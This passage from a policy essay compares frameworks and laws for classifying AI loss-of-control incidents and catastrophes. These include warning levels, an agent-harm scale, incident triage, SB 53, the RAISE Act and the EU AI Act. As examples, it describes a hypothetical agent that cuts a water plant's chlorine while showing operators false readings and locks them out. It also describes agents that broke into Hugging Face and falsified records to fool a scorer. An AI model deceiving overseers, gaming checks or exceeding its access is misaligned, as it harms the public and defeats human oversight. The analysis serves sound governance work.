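A loss of $1 scores 0, the $1.4 billion cut-off scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Every scenario falls above the cut-off. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller failures, but their selection method makes this inference weak, because people who write about AI catastrophes naturally choose catastrophic examples. Extinction is also unusually easy to price, as Stix and colleagues point out, which may help explain why it makes up a third of the sample.

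### One cost for two measures

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so each of the 12 scenarios has the same score on both. They justify this by arguing that harm usually lasts longer and costs more when it is harder to interrupt. That may be true of these scenarios, but the two measures can differ greatly. For example, people quickly reversed the trillion-dollar flash crash of 2010, but this method would score it about 81 on both.

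The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose an AI system has hidden copies of itself on computers around the world but has not yet harmed anyone. Stopping it would be extremely hard, but it would count as a Deviation because it has done almost no damage so far. Stix and colleagues suggest future research on cases in which severity and persistence differ. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the damage appears long after people have lost control.

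Another difficulty is that the grade depends on the dollar value given to each death. Stix and colleagues use $50,000 per life for the worst pandemic. At that value, an event would need 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion, and the 60 deaths at the water plant would come to $3 million. At $10 million per life, which is closer to what US agencies use, 140 deaths would be enough. The 60 deaths would come to $600 million, which is still short of $1.4 billion but above the $100 million cut-off that the 2011 assessment used for attacks on physical infrastructure. At this higher value, the choice between two lines of a government table determines whether 60 deaths count as a loss of control or as a Deviation, which means "some harm or inconvenience".

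The scheme is more useful for comparing possible catastrophes than for classifying smaller mass-harm episodes. Apollo Research's summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and presents it as a vocabulary for policymakers. But it recommends different legal obligations and emergency responses for each degree. If governments followed that advice, they would need a more exact boundary.

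### The system's motive and the operator's wishes

Placing an event on this scale does not require knowing what the AI system was trying to do. Stix and colleagues grouped their scenarios by outcome because most involved several overlapping mechanisms that they could not separate consistently.

They do think that only a malfunction can set off a loss of control, but they include two kinds. In misalignment, the system's goals differ from what people intended. In a "pure malfunction", the system fails for some other reason. For example, when users asked an early language model about one very rare string of characters, it explained the word "distribute" instead. The $2.3 trillion blackouts would still be Bounded if either kind of malfunction caused them.

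However, the intentions of the people in charge do matter. Suppose the water plant's operator uses the agent to murder 60 people. He has not lost control of the agent, because it does what he wants. If the agent instead kills 60 people by lowering the dose while showing a careful operator normal readings, she has lost control of it. An investigator doesn't need to know the agent's motive in either case, but does need to know what the operator had authorised. This is usually easier to establish than a motive, because written instructions and access settings will often show it.

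Two other definitions of loss of control also refer to what people wanted, through the words "unintended" and "authorised". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, published by RAND, a US research organisation) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank) defines it as a situation in which the system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

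The definitions would classify the Hugging Face intrusion differently. Oversight clearly failed to constrain OpenAI's agents, so the intrusion meets the RAND definition if its consequences were potentially catastrophic. OpenAI could not undo the break-in, but it could still deactivate the main model. If the IST definition requires an operator to have lost the ability to prevent, contain and reverse the outcome, the intrusion does not meet it. Under the Apollo scheme, the intrusion would probably be a Deviation unless it cost more than $1.4 billion.

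### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels, modelled on the systems governments use for terrorist threats. The levels describe how much evidence of a coming loss of control has accumulated across AI systems.

| Level | Main signs, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | No warning behaviour in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1. Low | Warning behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
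| 2. Medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that agree |
| 3. High | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4. Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5. Emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures do not work, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

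The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Several require a judgement about motive. For example, observers cannot report scheming without knowing what goals the system is pursuing.

This makes the levels harder to apply than they look. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list Palisade's shutdown experiments as a demonstration of self-preserving behaviour, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda disputed that interpretation. The indicators can also overlap. If a system hides an error to avoid being replaced, an observer could record deception, scheming and self-preservation. One behaviour would then supply all three indicators that level 4 mentions.

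The Hugging Face intrusion is also hard to place because it began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but reached a real company's systems and involved falsified records and unauthorised access, which are closer to level 4. The wording of the levels does not make clear whether an event must show all the signs at a level or only some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

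### Grading a single action

Grading what one system has done is simpler. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale for AI agents that use tools such as email and file storage. The scale was built for security tests in which an outsider tries to turn an agent against its user. Such tests usually record only whether the outsider succeeded, so a misplaced note and a leaked secret count the same.

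| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a safeguard blocked it |
| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only its user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only its user |
| L4 | Affected another person, an outside address or something shared |
| L5 | Gave someone new access or gained new powers |
| L6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions, each worse than the one before |

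Assessors set an action's level by checking, in order, whether it expanded anyone's access or powers, whether it affected other people, and whether anyone can undo it. The agent's overall rating is that of its worst action, unless its actions form an escalating chain.

An agent that saves an unwanted draft email, which its user can simply delete, is at L2. An agent that shares a confidential file with an outsider and gives that person lasting access is at L5. The second action ranks higher because its effects reach beyond the user and the outsider can keep using the access.

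At the water plant, the scale would show escalation before anyone became ill. Trimming the chlorine dose would be L4 because it affects the people who drink the water. Locking the operators out is arguably L5 because it gives the agent more power over the plant, and the whole sequence would be L6. But the scale grades the kind of action an agent took and doesn't measure how many people it harmed, so a single dose reduction that killed 60 people would still be L4, the same level as a harmful email to one outsider.

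Owiredu-Ashley says the three properties matter "independently of the attacker's intent", but the program that assigns the levels counts an action only if it advances the attacker's stated goal. Without that goal, the program could not distinguish a harmful email from one the user had asked for. The method works in a test because the researchers wrote the goal. In a real incident, investigators may not know the goal, or there may be no attacker, as at the water plant.

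He tested the scale on 410 runs in which four AI models used a simulated mailbox, calendar and file store. One safeguard reduced the attackers' success rate against a small model from 48 to 40 per cent, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. A security team that looked only at the success rate would have missed this increase, though with so few runs at those levels it could be due to chance.

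He also gave 188 of the runs to three other AI models, which graded them without seeing the program's answers. Each model gave the same grade as the program in 86 to 97 per cent of cases, although half the runs were harmless and most of those were easy to grade. All three models rated every escalating chain as L4. They identified the worst single action but did not account for a later step that made the situation graver. The sample contained only three such chains, so this result suggests a problem but does not establish an error rate.

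Whether an action is reversible also depends on where it happens. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only on a drive that keeps earlier versions. Someone therefore has to reassess each tool's effects in every new setting.

### Deciding who must be told

Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a procedure for a related decision, whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

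1. **Causation.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did an AI system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone extract a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
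5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, meaning level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The procedure has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Meeting any one of the conditions for immediate escalation is enough, even if nobody has been harmed. Otherwise, the outcome is generally "escalate" if the harm is at least severe and the incident spreads across borders.

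The water plant's 60 deaths are level 3 on the MIT scale. If they all occurred in one city and the agent only followed its operator's instructions, assessors would probably discard the incident, although local authorities would still have to investigate. If plants in other countries used the same agent, an alert would be more likely. If the developer had lost control of the agent, assessors would escalate at once, even before anyone fell ill.

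Gomez and colleagues tested the procedure on ten incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Hackers linked to China used an AI coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure |
| | Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produced sexual deepfakes |
| | Chatbot users suffered psychological harm |
| | Russian military intelligence spread AI-generated fake news |
| | A network of websites planted Russian disinformation in chatbots' training data |
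| Alert (2) | A platform for AI agents exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens |
| | A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, without confirming that AI was involved |
| | The Israeli military reportedly used Lavender and another system to find targets, which is a military use |
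| | OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

They conclude that the procedure worked reliably for severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI role, but less reliably for near misses and harm that builds up gradually.

The assessors discarded the ricin case because nobody had established that AI had played a part. If a chatbot had helped the suspects make a weapon, the same plot would have qualified for immediate escalation. So even when intent is not a criterion, a single finding about causation can move a case from the lowest outcome to the highest, much as a finding about intent can in genocide law.

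The ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and they are not fully independent, because the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They designed the procedure, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent set of correct answers, so the test shows where the criteria are hard to apply but does not give an error rate.

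### Why they left intent out

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible factors and rejected intent, partly because countries can decide whether to coordinate without knowing it. Their results fit this argument. Hackers spied on infrastructure deliberately, while nobody is known to have wanted chatbot users to become ill, yet both incidents needed an international response.

The second reason is that assessors can rarely determine intent when an incident is first reported. In the Minab and Lavender cases, for example, investigators and journalists still disagree about what the people involved knew. A criterion based on intent would either delay a warning or force assessors to guess.

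Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Health Regulations, under which countries report dangerous outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate, to the World Health Organization. Countries must report even a single case of some diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that infect people. This list was the model for the procedure's conditions for immediate escalation.

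Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so a new case would immediately raise suspicions of a laboratory accident or an attack. Police and intelligence agencies would want to know which it was. But neighbouring countries would need to look for cases and prepare vaccines either way, and the affected country would have to notify them without waiting to learn the cause.

The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can test a sample for smallpox, but there is no comparable test for whether a developer has lost control of an AI system. Experts do not even agree on what "loss of control" means, as the rival definitions show. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that a trigger works only if its terms are defined and somebody has the necessary data.

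Knowing who was responsible can still help with grouping. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the links between the Russian influence operations, and data from the AI systems would not have revealed those links. It helped assessors to know that the same organisation was behind the campaigns, though they did not need to know why Russia ran them. Investigating who was responsible can take as long as investigating motive.

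### Harms too small to count singly

Thousands of people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexual images of others without their consent, including images of minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The users did not coordinate. Assessors who rated each of the millions of images separately might place each one at level 2 or 3, below the level that triggers escalation.

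Gomez and colleagues avoid this by grouping incidents that share a root cause, which may be technical or may lie in the system's capabilities or the context of its use. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures in this way. The Grok images came from the same feature of the same product, so assessors could treat them as a single incident without showing that the users had a common plan. Grouping by cause suits AI systems well because one design decision can make the same harmful act easy for thousands of strangers.

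However, grouping does not settle how severe the total is. In one passage, Gomez and colleagues say that millions of images together reach level 4 or 5. In another, they report that under the scale's numerical definitions, the case scored only level 3 in several categories and did not reach level 4 in any. Escalation requires level 4, so the result seems to depend on the assessors' view that the harm was plainly severe. Gomez and colleagues note that regulators had treated it that way.

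They blame the severity scale, which has no good description of lost dignity or psychological distress and no way to combine moderate harm in several categories. They also want ratings to reflect who is harmed, since a deepfake of a child is legally different from one of an adult. Both changes could bring the scores closer to most people's judgement but would also give assessors more to disagree about.

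The chatbot users' case is more difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. They also cite reports of hospital admissions and deaths. By grouping these cases across several companies' chatbots, they reached the same result as for Grok, and the severity score has the same weakness.

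Nobody can tell from one conversation, also, whether a person would have become ill without the chatbot. Grouping conversations does not solve this by itself, because some people with these risk factors would have had them anyway. The 500,000 figure measures how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many of them ChatGPT harmed. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or follow the same people over time.

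### Harms that never stop

Grouping also requires assessors to decide where an incident begins and ends. Psychological harm from chatbots has no obvious start or finish, and it affects new users every week. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition", meaning a continuing harm that is usually minor in each case but affects a large population. They distinguish it from a hazard because the harm is already happening.

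Scales designed for events do not work well for ongoing harms from chatbots. Chatbots have users in many countries, so the criteria for cross-border spread are always met. If assessors escalate for that reason, the alert stays in place permanently and people learn to ignore it. But a harm that may affect hundreds of thousands of people never gets a response if assessors decline to escalate because nothing new has happened.

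Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common, severe or widely distributed the harm was. If 0.07 per cent of a chatbot's users normally showed signs of serious distress, a regulator could require a report when the share stayed above 0.1 per cent for a month. On ChatGPT's figures, that would mean about 200,000 more people than usual showing those signs.

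This approach would catch a sudden deterioration, such as one that followed a change to the model. But it may treat an unacceptable level of harm as normal because the level is stable. The Bank of England's rules address this by requiring firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues also mention fixed thresholds for particular kinds of harm, and a workable system would probably need both this approach and fixed thresholds.

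The available data can't yet be combined into a baseline for the industry, because they come from one-off studies that measure different things. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

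Gomez and colleagues would therefore start with common definitions, then add continuous monitoring, and only then set tolerances. Most of the information would have to come from AI developers, who can see problems first but have the least incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

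## What do AI laws count as a catastrophe?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require some reporting of AI incidents. Legislators had to specify which events count, and a large developer that fails to report one can be fined.

### California's definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which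 a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law uses a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that developers must report. There are four kinds:

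1. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
2. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
3. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

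Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

These definitions don't depend on what the developer intended. The closest they come to requiring fault is the word "foreseeable", which normally refers to what a developer could have anticipated, whether or not it did.

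Even if a frontier model had contributed to the Minab strike, the strike would probably not count as a catastrophe under the law, because officers approved it and it does not fit any of the three routes. If it did fit one, lawyers might have to decide whether the strike was lawful, because the law excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". The answer could depend on whether the planners were reckless. Facebook's part in Myanmar would not count either, since its ranking software was not a frontier model.

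### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

All four crimes on California's list require a particular mental state. Under state law, murder generally requires malice, meaning that the killer intended to kill or knew that the act endangered life and consciously disregarded the danger. Theft usually requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Assault requires less, but hitting someone purely by accident is not assault. SB 53 does not explain how a model could meet these requirements, and lawyers could read the clause in at least three ways.

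On the broadest reading, only outward conduct matters, so any unlawful killing by an unsupervised model would qualify. A regulator could apply this reading quickly, but "murder" would then cover deaths that would not be called murder if a person had caused them. The legislature also left manslaughter off the list, which suggests it did not mean to include every killing.

The narrowest reading would require the model itself to have malice. Under that reading, a court that doubted whether software has mental states could never apply the word "murder", and judges usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect. A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar clause in New York's bill, thought the clause was meant to reject the argument that AI systems cannot commit such crimes because they lack minds.

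The most natural reading lies between these. A regulator would imagine a person who did what the model did, with the same information and the same apparent aims, and decide whether that person would be guilty. The regulator would not have to decide whether the model has a mind, but would still need evidence of what the model predicted and what it was working towards. The Hugging Face investigators had only part of that evidence.

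The task is still easier than proving murder in a criminal trial, because the attorney general would be seeking a civil penalty, which normally requires proof only that a claim is more likely true than not. Developers also have to assess catastrophic risks in advance, when they can plan for a type of behaviour without working out the motive behind a particular act.

The table shows how the middle reading applies to the water plant if the agent runs on a frontier model, 60 people die and the developer could have foreseen the risk.

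| Version | Route that might apply | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator closely directs the agent to lower the dose because he wants people to die | None, since he supervises the agent and it obeys him | Probably not |
| The unsupervised agent lowers the dose to save money, with no sign that it foresaw deaths | Conduct that would be a crime, but a person with the same information would lack malice | Probably not |
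| The unsupervised agent predicts deaths in its written reasoning and goes ahead | Conduct that would be murder | Probably |
| The agent lowers the dose and shows a careful operator false readings | Evading the control of its user | Probably |

The definition therefore excludes the deliberate murder of 60 people but includes a deception that nobody wanted. This makes some sense in a law about developers, because prosecutors can already charge the operator with murder, and the company that sold him a cost-cutting agent may have had no way to detect his plan. But a general classification of AI catastrophes based on the statute would leave out one of the worst versions of the case.

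The other routes also use words that imply an aim. A model that loses contact because of a network fault has not obviously "evaded" control, and "deceptive techniques" suggests more than an inaccurate report. The Hugging Face agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, which could be a critical safety incident of the fourth kind even though nobody was hurt. The exception for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking skill, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a scorer is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring", or that the deception did not show materially increased catastrophic risk.

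### New York removes the mental states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally specified mental states. The bill that legislators passed in 2025, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A model could cause such a harm by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would, "if committed by a human", be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

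Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that she signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

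The later version keeps the comparison with a human criminal and the requirement that no person was meaningfully in charge, but drops the explicit reference to intent, recklessness and gross negligence. Mental states still matter because they are part of the definitions of murder, assault, extortion and theft, but the list of crimes is much shorter and no longer includes manslaughter or negligent homicide.

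The final act lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more in the 2025 bill to more than 50, but it excluded manslaughter, which the bill had covered. Suppose that the water-plant episode caused 60 deaths and few serious injuries among the survivors, and that the agent behaved in a way that would make a person guilty of manslaughter. The episode would fall outside the bill because it caused too few casualties, and outside the final act because manslaughter does not qualify.

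The amendment also dropped a rule about harm caused by other people. Under the 2025 bill, harm by an "intervening human actor" did not count as the developer's doing unless further conditions applied (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*). One condition was that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final act only preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible.

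### Illinois and three laws of murder

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the 50-person threshold, the three routes and the comparison with human crimes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Act's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

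The same words could still produce different results, because the three states define murder differently and none of the AI laws specifies whose definition applies. Suppose the water-plant agent estimated a one-in-ten chance of deaths and went ahead. In California, a person who did this might be guilty of murder for consciously disregarding a danger to life. First-degree murder in Illinois generally requires at least knowledge of a "strong probability" of death or great bodily harm, and one in ten may not be strong enough. In New York, a reckless killing is murder only if the killer also showed depraved indifference to human life.

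A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make liability depend partly on the developer's state of mind. As introduced by a state senator in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Intent and recklessness would help to decide who pays after a catastrophe, not whether one had occurred. A negligent developer could escape liability for a harm of any size, so victims would have to prove awareness that is hard to establish inside a large organisation.

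### The federal draft

In October 2026, reporters learned that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law. The draft is private, so its terms are known only from second-hand accounts. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order blocking the model, and no other federal body could suspend one.

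Under the draft, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If this account is complete, the draft has no equivalent of the states' clause on murder, assault, extortion and theft, so a judge would not have to compare a model with a human criminal. But the law would not cover a model that helped someone build a chemical weapon. It would also not cover an authorised agent that endangered thousands of people through a water system without a cyberattack or an escape from control, even if the agent's reasoning showed that it expected deaths.

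Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its proposed law defines a catastrophe, since the law would apply to its models and override some state rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte as that bill's sponsors and mentions another draft in the Senate. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early draft. The law firm added that no incident the leading developers had disclosed so far had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

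### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
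- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition does not mention intent or include a comparison with a human criminal. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission explained that "indirectly" can cover harm that follows a human decision, such as when a doctor relies on an AI system's mistaken analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment.

Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for providers of high-risk AI systems, once the Act's high-risk rules apply to them. A provider must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction could preserve some of the evidence an investigator would need to determine the system's intent, although the duty to report does not depend on intent.

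Developers of the most capable models can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's four reporting tiers give a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must also define its own risk tiers, based mainly on what its models can do, so some of the code's categories apply before any incident.

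Intent appears elsewhere in the Act. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The ban on certain manipulative systems covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator can rely on the effect without proving that it was intended.

| Law or draft | Casualties | Time limit for reporting | Mental state in the definition |
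|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50, or one if loss of control or interference with weights causes it | 15 days | Implied by the four crimes |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 bill | 100 or more | Replaced before taking effect | Intent, recklessness or gross negligence, in an imagined human |
| New York RAISE Act, final | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours | As in California |
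| Anthropic's draft, as reported | A risk of more than 50 | 72 hours, for evaluators who find an imminent risk | None reported |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | One | 2 to 15 days | None |

### Forty-nine and fifty-one

With a numerical threshold, as with a finding about intent, a small difference in the facts can decide whether a legal duty applies, even though a number looks more objective. Suppose a frontier model gives expert help with a chemical weapon to a terrorist, whose attack kills or seriously injures 49 people and does little property damage. The attack has not reached California's threshold, so the developer probably has no duty to report it. If two more people are seriously injured, the developer must report it, although the model gave the same help.

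"Probably" is necessary because the first kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A regulator could argue that the model had created a risk of more than 50 casualties and that this risk materialised in the attack, even though fewer people were hurt. A developer would reply that such a risk materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. The developer's reading fits the wording slightly better, but the regulator's fits the law's purpose of warning the state about dangerous models.

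The casualty count can also change. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so two hospitals might classify the same patient differently, and someone in intensive care may die weeks later. The cut-off is also easy to misstate. The statute requires more than 50 casualties, but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary gives the cut-off as "50 or more", which would wrongly include an incident with exactly 50.

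The number of people harmed hardly matters for some incidents. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured one person, the developer would have to report it under the rule on loss of control. In the EU, one death is enough, so the threshold falls between a fatal accident and one that everybody narrowly survived.

Another difficulty is that the casualties must come from "a single incident". Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't provide for adding related incidents together. If one model caused a single death in each of sixty cities, a regulator would have to argue that the shared cause made the deaths one incident. Otherwise, each death would count as a separate incident, well below the threshold.

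### Waiting for someone to be hurt

Gomez and colleagues also object that most legal triggers depend on confirmed harm. Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons. The developer may detect the theft within hours but cannot see what the thief does with the model if he runs it on his own computers. Under California's rules, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. By then the state has lost its best chance to respond, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

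The definition they cite comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections, where property damage is also enough to qualify. The definition for developers' reports leaves out property damage, so the reporting duty requires a more serious result than their criticism suggests.

They would require a report before anyone is hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They found that only one of the triggers they examined applies without confirmed harm, SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers. The five-day tier in the EU's code seems to be another, because its wording covers the theft of model weights whether or not anyone has used them. Large developers in California must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal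 use, but these are a poor substitute for a report of a theft.

They also object that developers cannot test for some of the triggers. To know whether an incident infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, a company would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious harm" to health is also hard to test for without an agreed measure of seriousness. The states' comparison with human crimes is similarly hard to apply, since a developer with 72 hours to report may not know what consequences its model predicted.

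Numerical thresholds avoid that problem but can miss serious harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both of SB 53's thresholds. They prefer the approach in EU rules for financial firms, which use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000.

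### The case for bright lines

Clear thresholds let companies know their duties before anything goes wrong. A developer can write a procedure that starts when the fifty-first person is seriously injured, but it cannot do the same for an event that is "grave". Clear thresholds are also easier for regulators to enforce, because they can prove a death toll from public records, while companies can dispute whether each incident meets a vague standard. Penalties depend on the definition too, so it is only fair that a company can tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

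California's SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier developer, which determines who the law covers, each year. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify.

These arguments are strongest where crossing the threshold triggers a light duty, such as filing a short confidential report. If the threshold is too low, companies file some unnecessary reports and officials spend time reading them, but the state may miss a warning if it is too high. That favours a low threshold for reports, such as the single death used by the EU, and a few triggers that do not depend on harm. Halting a model is much more drastic and can affect millions of users, so a higher threshold is easier to defend there.

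The threshold in Anthropic's draft, as reported, applies to predicted harm. Investigators can count 51 victims after an attack, but a judge deciding whether to halt a model would have to estimate how many people it might hurt. Two experts could agree on everything known about the model, yet one might expect 10 casualties and the other 10,000. The reports also don't specify how likely the harm must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, but a judge could reasonably decide that such a small chance is not an "imminent" risk.

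## Should intent be part of the classification?

The table applies six of the frameworks to four episodes. In the water-plant episode, the operator built the agent himself on a frontier model and went ahead after reading the engineer's warning about heavy rain. The agent followed his instructions. TASRA, by Critch and Russell, sorts risks by what a technology's creators expected. The *Loss of Control Playbook* is by Apollo Research. A dagger marks a result published by Gomez and colleagues. The other entries come from applying each framework's rules to the known facts, and another assessor could dispute several of them.

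| Episode | Genocide law | TASRA | MIT FutureTech severity level | *Loss of Control Playbook* | Gomez and colleagues' triage | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water plant | No | Wilful indifference | 3 | Not loss of control | Discard | Probably not covered |
| Minab strike | No | Probably state weaponization | 4 | Not loss of control | Discard | Probably not covered |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Probably worse than expected | 1 for physical harm | Probably Deviation | Escalate, if OpenAI lost control | Possibly reportable |
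| Grok deepfakes | No | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | 3 in several categories† | Not loss of control | Escalate† | Not covered |

### Where the disagreements come from

Every case in the table gets the same classification under genocide law, because no public evidence suggests that anyone aimed to destroy a protected group. A strike that killed more than 150 people therefore falls in the same category as a break-in that injured nobody.

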